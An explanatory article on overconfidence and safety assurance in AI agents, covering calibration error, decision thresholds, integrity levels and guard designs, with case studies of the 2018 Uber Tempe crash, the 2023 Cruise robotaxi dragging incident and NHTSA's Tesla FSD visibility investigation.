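# Safety risks of AI agents in driving, medical diagnosis and fusion reactor control

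## What overconfidence is and how safety-critical systems are assured

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include railway signals, aircraft controls and the shutdown systems of nuclear reactors, and engineers have spent decades learning how to make such systems fail rarely. Machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from training data instead of following rules written by a person, is newer to this field. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers. Hospitals use software that reads scans or warns of infection, and doctors and patients ask general-purpose language models about symptoms. In a few fusion laboratories, neural networks have controlled the superheated gas, or plasma, inside experimental machines.

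The robotaxi and the plasma controller are AI agents, which are systems that repeatedly take in information and choose actions towards a goal. A robotaxi combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to estimate what is around it, and sets the steering and brakes many times a second without a human driver. A plasma controller works in a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. It reads magnetic sensors and sets the voltages on the magnet coils. Most diagnostic tools are advisory systems, which produce a finding or a score and leave a person to decide what to do with it. That person may catch an error, but people also tend to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, which is known as automation bias.

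The time available to correct a mistake differs greatly across the three fields. In driving, it may be a second or two. A wrong diagnosis can often be corrected hours or months later. A fusion plasma can escape control within thousandths of a second, too fast for any operator to respond, but in today's experimental machines the main risk is to the equipment.

A system is overconfident when it gives a wrong output a higher probability, or acts on it with more certainty, than its record justifies. Every system described here makes errors, and overconfidence removes the visible doubt that would otherwise prompt a second check or the use of a backup.

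### Calibration

Anyone with a record of a system's past predictions can check its stated confidence against what happened. A system is well calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80 percent of the events it gives an 80 percent probability happen. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus report from the body that advises the US government on science, gives the example of software that predicts where a pedestrian is heading. If the software gives a probability of 0.99 that its set of likely destinations contains the true one, the set must contain it 99 percent of the time.

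The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins of similar stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |share correct − average confidence|

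Take an invented image classifier with 1,000 predictions on record.

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 5 points | 2.5 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 80% | 0 points | 0.0 |
| 60% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 10 points | 2.0 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 4.5 percentage points, or 0.045. Both gaps reflect overconfidence, but the formula uses their absolute values, so an underconfident classifier could have the same ECE.

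An average like this can hide poor calibration in particular conditions. Suppose that 50 of the 300 predictions in the middle row come from night scenes, and that only 20 of those are correct, against 220 of the 250 daytime ones. The row's overall accuracy is still 80 percent, which matches the classifier's confidence exactly, but its accuracy at night is only 40 percent. For this reason the National Academies want engineers to measure calibration separately within each scenario. A well-calibrated predictor can also be useless. A forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, has an ECE of zero, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

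Modern concern about calibration goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss, Sun and colleagues, 2017), which found that the deep networks of that time were more accurate than their smaller predecessors but much worse calibrated. One 110-layer network, sorting small pictures into 100 classes, had an ECE of 16.5 points. Dividing its raw scores by a single constant, fitted on data held back from training, reduced the ECE to 1.3 points. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows a related pattern in a language model. On a set of exam questions, the base model had an ECE of 0.7 points, which rose to 7.4 points after the further training that made it an assistant.

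In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti, Han and colleagues (2025) asked leading models of early 2025 to attach a confidence to each answer on very hard expert questions. The models mostly answered wrongly and confidently, with calibration errors above 70 points on a measure similar to the ECE. But the researchers had removed questions that leading models could answer, which raises the measured error, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The New Lines Institute (2026), a US think tank, argues that current systems' benchmark scores keep rising without a matching gain in real-world reliability. This is a policy argument that draws on the National Academies report, and it is weaker evidence than a measurement would be. A hospital or carmaker that wants to know how well a model is calibrated has to measure it on its own task.

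### When a risk is large enough to act on

How much a wrong probability matters depends on the decision based on it. Suppose a system puts the probability of some danger at p and can either act (brake, raise an alarm, shut the plasma down) or carry on. Cf is the loss from a needless action, and Cm is the loss from a missed danger. We assume for now that acting prevents the harm completely.

If the system acts, it pays only when there was no danger, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × Cf. If it carries on, it pays only when there was one, and the expected cost is p × Cm. Acting is the cheaper choice when

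(1 − p) × Cf < p × Cm

and collecting the terms in p gives the rule:

act when p > Cf / (Cf + Cm)

If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm (Cf = 1, Cm = 99), the threshold is 1/100, or 1 percent. The system should then act even though 98 or 99 of every 100 alarms at that level will be needless.

If the true risk is 2 percent but the system reports 0.1 percent, the report falls below the threshold and the system does not act. Over 10,000 such situations it misses all 200 dangers, for a loss of 200 × 99 = 19,800. Acting every time would have meant 9,800 needless actions, for a loss of 9,800. Overconfidence about safety therefore roughly doubles the loss.

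The gap between 0.1 and 2 percent is 1.9 percentage points, which would add little to an ECE, much less than the error of the invented classifier above. When a danger is rare and severe, a system can look well calibrated on average and still be on the wrong side of the only threshold that matters.

The assumption that acting averts all the harm is optimistic. If it averts only a fraction e, the threshold becomes Cf / (Cf + e × Cm). With the same Cf and Cm and e = 0.5, that is about 2 percent, so late action is worth taking only at higher risks. A car that brakes with 10 metres to go prevents less harm than one that brakes with 40, so its needless stops are harder to justify. The values of Cf and Cm are also partly judgements. A needless stop on a fast road can cause a rear-end collision, and nurses learn to ignore alarms that go off for no reason. Two careful people could put Cm at 99 or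 at 2,000 and get thresholds that differ by a factor of about twenty.

A system also usually has more than two options. The National Academies point out that if a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and move closer, which may let it identify the object, or turn up its headlights at night. If the object is unfamiliar and looks able to move, the car should give it a very wide margin. Such precautions have little downside, so they are worth taking even when the risk is low, but only a system that detects its own uncertainty can choose them at the right moment.

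The same arithmetic helps explain why language models guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025) observed that most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores lower than "I don't know", however unlikely it is to be right, so training models to do well on such tests rewards confident answers. They proposed deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error, which makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

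### Confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions

A controller that outputs a steering angle or a coil voltage can be overconfident even though it outputs no probability. Under the threshold rule, with the values above, a car should hold its speed towards an unidentified object only if the risk is under 1 percent, so a car that does this is acting as if the risk were that low. If 2 percent of such encounters turn out to be dangerous, the behaviour was overconfident, regardless of what the software computed.

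Drone racing provides a harmless example. The National Academies describe a drone whose controller learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the experiment's organisers altered the track slightly, human champions easily beat the learned controllers. Such a controller issues commands on an altered track just as it does on the old one, and nothing in the commands shows that the track has changed.

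The altered track is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. The National Academies trace it to several causes. Training data may leave out some of the conditions the designers meant to cover, as when a system trained on clear pictures of stop signs has to recognize them in snow or haze. Engineers may have trained the model in a simulator that differs from the real world because real examples were rare or dangerous to collect. The mix of cases may also change, as when a model trained to read scans at a university hospital is used at one that treats mostly veterans or rural patients, where conditions that were rare in its training data are common. Sometimes the shift reveals that a model relied on a shortcut, as with a classifier that seemed to tell bears from dogs but was relying on snow in the background.

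A classifier's confidence often does not fall along with its accuracy, which makes its errors more dangerous. Part of the reason is how it produces its probabilities. The network computes one raw score for each class. A last step called softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to 1. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the first class gets 88 percent. With scores of 6 and 0, it gets 99.8 percent. The calculation does not measure whether the input resembles the training data. If the known classes are pedestrian, cyclist and car, and a kangaroo crosses the road, the probabilities of those three classes still sum to 100 percent. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that, for a widely used family of networks, confidence in some class climbs towards 100 percent as an input moves far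 enough from the training data in almost any direction.

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the situation itself, such as a blurred image or a pedestrian hidden behind a van. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data. Softmax probabilities mostly track aleatoric uncertainty rather than the epistemic uncertainty that unfamiliar inputs cause. One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks separately and measure how much their answers differ. This helps, but networks trained on the same images can have the same gaps and agree on a wrong answer.

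Recalibration, the simple fix that worked in 2017, depends on having the right data. The National Academies note that it needs comparatively little data, but that the data must resemble what the system will encounter after deployment. For example, a recalibration constant fitted to summer driving gives no assurance that the system's confidence will be accurate in winter.

Designers therefore add a novelty detector, which is supposed to raise an alarm when an input is unlike anything in training. But a network learns only the features that helped with its training task. If a new kind of object differs from the known ones in some respect that never varied in the training data, the network may represent it just as it represents a familiar object, and the detector then cannot flag it. Engineers also cannot fully test such a detector before deployment. They can leave some known kinds of input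 out of training and count how many the detector catches, but only deployment can show whether those resemble the new inputs it will encounter.

### Hazards, integrity levels and safety cases

Safety engineers don't expect perfect components, and their methods start from the harm. A hazard is a circumstance that could cause harm, such as a car travelling towards a pedestrian faster than it can stop. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Risk combines severity with frequency, so a rare catastrophe and a common minor injury can carry comparable risk. The National Academies, adapting international standards, define a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that context. That level changes over time, and the Wright brothers accepted far more danger than an airline passenger would. Airlines have since reduced the fatality risk on jets to 0.11 per million flights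 in 2022, or one fatal accident in about 25,000 years of daily flying.

For each hazard, engineers choose a safeguard and a fallback, which is what the system does when it cannot continue safely, such as stopping, handing over to a person or shutting down. They then decide how reliable the safeguard has to be. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions built from electronics and software, grades the required reliability in four safety integrity levels (SILs). It sets one scale for functions that operate at most about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions in frequent or continuous use, such as brakes.

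| Level | Rare use: chance of failing when needed | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The required safety integrity level (SIL) depends on how much the risk must be reduced. If a process would cause a serious accident once in 10 years without protection, and the tolerable rate is once in 50,000 years, the protection must cut the risk by a factor of 5,000. It may therefore fail on at most 1 demand in 5,000, which puts it in SIL 3. The National Academies suggest traffic lights as a typical SIL 1 case and the electronic flight controls of an aircraft as SIL 4. A higher level also requires more redundancy, stricter design rules and more thorough checking,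 because software fails through design mistakes rather than wearing out at a measurable rate like a valve.

Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the top levels. If a system runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/T per hour, at 95 percent confidence. Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour would therefore take 3 billion hours of testing without a dangerous failure, or some 340,000 years, and a significant software update would put much of that evidence in doubt. The central argument of *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) is that claims of very low failure rates require both tests and a near-complete understanding of how the system works and of everything that could go wrong.

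A safety case is a document that brings all this together into a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Robotaxi companies now write them too. The argument holds only for the stated use, which for an automated car means driving within its operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its designers meant it to work).

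Much of this tradition deals with faults, meaning parts that break or code that departs from its specification. A network that mistakes a white lorry for bright sky has no fault in that sense, because every component did what it was built to do. Most overconfident errors happen this way, when a system works as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities. The automotive standard ISO 21448 covers this source of harm under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

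### A simple layer over a complex controller

If engineers cannot verify a learned controller, they can add a simpler component that checks its commands, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard. The guard compares each command with a fixed limit that engineers have derived and checked by conventional methods. If the command would cross the limit, the guard blocks it and triggers the fallback.

For a car, the limit can be a stopping distance. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with half a second of delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car travels 7.5 metres before the brakes engage and about 19 metres more before it stops. A guard that brakes whenever an obstacle in the lane is nearer than 27 metres takes a few lines of code. It does not need to identify the obstacle, and its developers can examine every path through the code.

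A guard that blocks dangerous commands can make a system much safer. If the controller issues a dangerous command once in 100 hours and the guard fails to stop 1 in 1,000 of these, one gets through every 100,000 hours on average. This calculation is valid only if the controller and guard fail independently. If 1 in 20 dangerous commands has a cause that also stops the guard from working, such as fog obscuring a camera they share, one gets through about every 2,000 hours, roughly fifty times as often. The guard therefore needs its own sensors and logic.

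An independent guard is hard to build for driving because it must perceive the other traffic, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that in many systems this is difficult without machine learning. They propose nesting the guards, so that one using some learned perception is checked by a simpler or different one, and so on until the last is conventional. The scheme is much easier to apply where an ordinary instrument can measure the danger directly, as with the current in a reactor's magnet coil. In diagnosis, the guard is usually a doctor, who is independent only to the extent that she forms her own view.

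They contrast this approach with assuring the learned component itself through careful training and examination. They believe the understanding this would require is currently out of reach, and they regard proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" as speculative, though they accept that practical systems will need something from both approaches. Setting a guard's limit also involves a trade-off, because a cautious limit makes it step in needlessly, which is Cf again, and a loose one makes it miss cases.

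### What machine learning breaks

The National Academies committee found that machine learning disrupts the established methods at several points, starting with the specification. A conventional component has a written description of what it should do, and engineers verify it line by line against that description. For a learned component, the specification is in effect the set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and lidar reading. Nobody knows how to define formally what it means for an image to contain a car, and mathematical proof methods do not yet scale to networks of the size in use. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing, which has the limits just described.

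Inspection does not work either, because engineers cannot search millions or billions of numerical parameters for a gap in coverage as they would search source code. Small deliberate changes to an input can also produce a wrong output. In a well-known demonstration, a pattern too faint for people to see made a network label a school bus an ostrich.

Learning algorithms minimise the average error over the data, which often means doing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. Safety engineering prioritises the rare cases because severe harms tend to occur there. The National Academies propose that designers list the scenarios a system will face, set an accuracy target for each according to the harm at stake, and collect data until the system meets those targets. An independent team would gather its own data to check the result.

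If a car's safety case holds only in dry daylight, the car must detect when conditions leave that operational design domain. A learned component that does this from camera images will sometimes miss the change, and the car will then drive outside its safety case without warning.

The National Academies committee compares the 97.0 percent accuracy of a leading image classifier with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or 99.9999999 percent accuracy, which it calls a common baseline for safety-critical systems. It concludes that existing machine learning methods cannot close the gap alone. The comparison is rough. The 97.0 percent comes from a 2019 paper by Tan and Le and is the share of images for which the right label was among the network's five best guesses. With one guess, accuracy was about 84 percent, and later networks have passed 90 percent. The classifier's error rate is also measured per image,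 while the baseline refers to failures of a whole system. A car can mislabel one image without the whole system failing, because it detects the same pedestrian in many successive frames and with several sensors. Still, a 3 percent error rate is 30 million times 10⁻⁹, too large a gap for a change of units to eliminate.

The committee's main solution is system design that uses calibrated uncertainty. If a component could report its uncertainty for each case, the system could rely on it when uncertainty is low, with a far lower error rate than average, and switch to other sensors or a fallback otherwise. This works only if the low-uncertainty cases really are safe. An overconfident component reports low uncertainty even when it is wrong, so the system relies on its wrong answers instead of switching.

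The report describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024 and mostly covers physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and power grids, rather than chatbots. Its conclusions therefore apply more directly to robotaxis and plasma controllers than to a language model that suggests a diagnosis.

### Where the international standards stand

International standards bodies began work on the same problem with a survey, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It distinguishes AI inside a safety function, AI used to design safety functions, and conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe. The third category is the guard described earlier. As a technical report, TR 5469 provides information and sets no requirements. Commenting on its publication in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) wrote that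 how to verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical uses remains an open question.

A successor series, TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because existing cross-sector safety standards do not comprehensively address AI, which makes it hard for industries to adopt the technology. A joint group of specialists in AI and functional safety is writing the series. ISO/IEC registered the first part as a project in May 2024. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for that part from DIN, the German standards body, it will contain requirements for the same three uses of AI and will apply together with existing functional safety standards, so IEC 61508 and its integrity levels stay in force. The second part gives guidance, and the third gives examples of application. ISO/IEC closed a comment period on the third part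 on 11 April 2026, when the text was still a committee draft that national experts could change.

AI safety standards have developed a little faster for road vehicles. ISO published a preliminary standard, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024.

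## The Uber test car in Tempe and the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

In March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Both cars had detected the pedestrian several seconds before hitting her. Investigators found no broken part in either car.

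### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue just before 10 p.m., at a point with street lighting but no crosswalk. The car, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, was following a fixed test route at about 44 mph (71 km/h). One employee sat in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

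| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
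| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal for that type of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to travel along that lane. An object labeled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Each time the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions. A single position gives no direction of travel, so after most label changes the software treated Herzberg as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for the software to collect a few positions, it used the goal for that label and predicted that she would move along the road instead of across it.

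The software might have predicted her path correctly if it had consistently labeled her a pedestrian, because it could work out a crossing path from a pedestrian's measured speed. But it never gave her that label, and its designers had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals it could assign. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they regularly encountered them.

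At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. At 1.2 seconds it relabelled her and placed her fully in the car's path, so the plan no longer worked. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard, without alerting the operator. Uber had introduced this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the software could brake up to its limits only if doing so would avoid the crash altogether. It would not, so with 0.2 seconds left the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

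The rule against braking merely to soften a crash is hard to defend, because people survive slower impacts far more often than faster ones. Under the threshold rule, forbidding such braking amounts to assuming that it prevents none of the harm once a crash is unavoidable. That assumption raises the threshold to 100 percent, so no level of danger justifies hard braking.

The one-second delay probably mattered less than it seems to. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. By a rough calculation, braking at once within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to 30–35 mph, because the limits made the braking force build up slowly. With the quicker build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. The car lost much more time in the preceding four seconds of wrong predictions.

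Overconfidence describes those four seconds well. The car held its speed towards an object whose label switched several times in about a second. The switching showed that the classification was uncertain, but no rule made the car slow down in response. In the last second, the problem was too little trust in the system's alarms. The software had by then raised a correct alarm, but the engineers' rule discounted it and relied on the operator to compensate.

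The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that she was looking down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact, looked up with about 1 second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the well-documented tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails.

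Uber's managers had made that lapse more likely and more dangerous. In autumn 2017 they cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. Uber's checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

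The managers had also given up a guard of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby describe. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, a simpler system with its own radar and camera, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo had judged the two systems incompatible because their radars shared a frequency and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also recreated the crash on a closed track, using an unmodified car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

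Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state a week later. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, at no more than 25 mph and with a second employee back in the car. The revised software kept an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, allowed for people crossing the road anywhere, and braked without delay even if braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber also left the car's factory braking system on, because preventing conflicts with its own system had required only changing a radar frequency and setting which brake command took priority. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg.

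None of these changes required an advance in machine learning, and Uber could have made most of them before the crash through ordinary engineering and management. Inadequate safety work therefore explains Herzberg's death better than any inherent limit of the technology. The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine. Arizona had not required Uber to apply for permission or submit a safety plan. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

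### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise's robotaxi had nobody in the driver's seat. Most of what is known about its crash comes from two reviews Cruise paid for: an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent and an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into the company's dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both with California's utilities commission, after redacting parts of the engineering analysis to protect business secrets. Exponent worked from data Cruise supplied and did not assess the company's wider approach to safety.

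At about 9:29 p.m. the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. When the light turned green, both set off. On the far side of the junction a woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The robotaxi had been tracking her for more than half a minute and had correctly labelled her as a pedestrian. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph (35 km/h) without braking, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi's software had compared her predicted path and the Nissan's with its own planned route, but it did not account for a possible collision between her and the Nissan.

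The Nissan carried the pedestrian on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds and then threw her into the robotaxi's lane, where she landed 0.78 seconds before the second impact. According to Exponent, that was the last moment when braking could have prevented the impact. By then the software was detecting her tumbling body only intermittently. It began to brake and steer 0.25 seconds before contact, and braking cut the speed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her as well, since drivers typically take more than a second to react even to a hazard they expect. It also noted that earlier braking might have made the impact less severe, but did not calculate by how much.

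A human driver would probably have done better after the impact. The robotaxi's front bumper had struck the woman, but the collision software recorded a side impact. The software located impacts using the most recent track of the object the car had hit. The lidar sensors could pick up only one of the woman's legs, which was raised and bent towards the next lane, and the resulting track did not match her real position. The software's rules therefore called for an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road, instead of the emergency stop required after a frontal impact.

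The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, moved off again within a tenth of a second and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. The car finally stopped 8.8 seconds after hitting her because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction that required an immediate stop.

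Cruise designed the pull-over as a safe fallback, and it is usually safer than stopping in a live lane, where other traffic can hit the car. But it is safe only if nobody is in the car's path or underneath it, which is least certain just after a collision. Cruise's collision rules also treated anything other than a motor vehicle or a similarly large object as a vulnerable road user, the category for people outside vehicles. The software was therefore already responding as if the car had hit a person, but it was wrong about where she was.

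Waiting in the lane blocks traffic and carries some risk of a rear-end collision, but driving off with someone underneath can kill them. Under the threshold rule, with the 99-to-1 ratio used earlier, the car should have stayed where it was if the chance of a person being under it exceeded 1 percent. Just after a car has hit a pedestrian, the chance is surely higher than that, whichever side the impact was on.

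The side-impact finding was overconfident. The software settled on one location from a view of one leg, and the car then made a manoeuvre that was safe only if that location was right. Software that estimated its own uncertainty could have defaulted to the emergency stop. The map error, however, was a defect in the data and had nothing to do with confidence. With a correct map, the car might have stayed where it was despite the wrong finding. Better calibration would not have made the pull-over rule sound either, because a person hit by the side of a car can also fall under its wheels. Engineers find such flaws by asking how each fallback could itself cause harm.

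Cruise's remote assistance workers could not make up for this, because they respond to a driverless car's requests for help but do not steer it, and the second movement lasted only about seven seconds. Fortune (2024) reported that the company's exhaustive internal investigation could not establish exactly what the workers saw that evening. In interview notes from the following week, one worker described seeing and hearing "the bumps", and another recalled that the car was already pulling over.

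### What Cruise told its regulators

Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that ended before the car pulled over. The first news reports blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, whose driver had fled, and Cruise's executives concentrated on correcting them. Shortly after midnight, the communications team drafted a statement for reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. This was false, but Quinn Emanuel found that the team did not yet know that. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer posted in the company's chat channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath. By 6:28 a.m., staff had a link to the full 45-second video. More than 100 employees learned of the dragging before that day's meetings with officials, but Cruise did not correct what it had told the press.

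In those meetings Cruise's representatives planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". They did not mention the dragging to the state and federal regulators, and in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. But the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, said in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the footage shown at its meeting ended at the car's first stop, and that it heard about the second movement from another agency. It received the full video on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel's inquiry could not settle which version Cruise had played to the DMV, but judged that on the whole the evidence favoured the full one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, received the full video within hours of its own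 meeting.

Quinn Emanuel blamed the failure on poor leadership, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead. There are reasons to treat that last finding with caution. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers but none of the officials who had been in the meetings. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. In November 2024, in an agreement with the US Justice Department, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

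The DMV had acted much sooner, suspending Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing on 24 October 2023, as California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced. Its order suspended the commercial permit on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless service across the country that week, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change the software that had made the car pull over. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that by January 2024 the chief executive had resigned, nine other executives had lost their jobs and the company had laid off 24 percent of its staff.

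The financial penalties were small, and all were for what Cruise had reported rather than how its car had driven. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the California utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete reports under the federal crash-reporting rules, and a $500,000 criminal fine under the agreement with the Justice Department. Cruise did not carry the public in a driverless car after October 2023, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding its robotaxi business, having put more than $10 billion into it. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, so the crash was at most part of the reason.

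## Tesla and Avride cars that rely on a watching human

Millions of private cars now depend on a watching driver, much as Uber's test car in Tempe did on its operator. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels by how the system and the person divide the work.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns or brakes briefly at most | Drive |
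| 1 | Controls steering or speed | Do the rest of the driving and supervise |
| 2 | Controls steering and speed | Watch the road constantly and correct errors |
| 3 | Does all the driving in stated conditions | Take over when asked |
| 4 | Does all the driving in stated conditions, and its own fallback | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | As level 4, wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

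Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can steer, brake, change lanes and follow a route through a city, but it is at level 2 because the level depends on who is responsible for watching the road, and with FSD that is the driver. Avride's test cars and Tesla's robotaxis use automated driving systems, and the employees on board are an extra safeguard during development.

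At level 2, the driver has to watch the system, take over when it fails, and judge whether conditions suit it. In its first request to Tesla for information about poor visibility, NHTSA suggested that some drivers may not know they have to make that judgment.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

FSD relies only on cameras to detect the road. Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021 and added software, the degradation detection system, that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver. If this system fails, the car keeps driving without warning the driver.

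NHTSA began investigating in October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 it moved the case to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. Investigators also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

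NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, the system either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later and began work on an update to the detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned about the updated system as well as the original.

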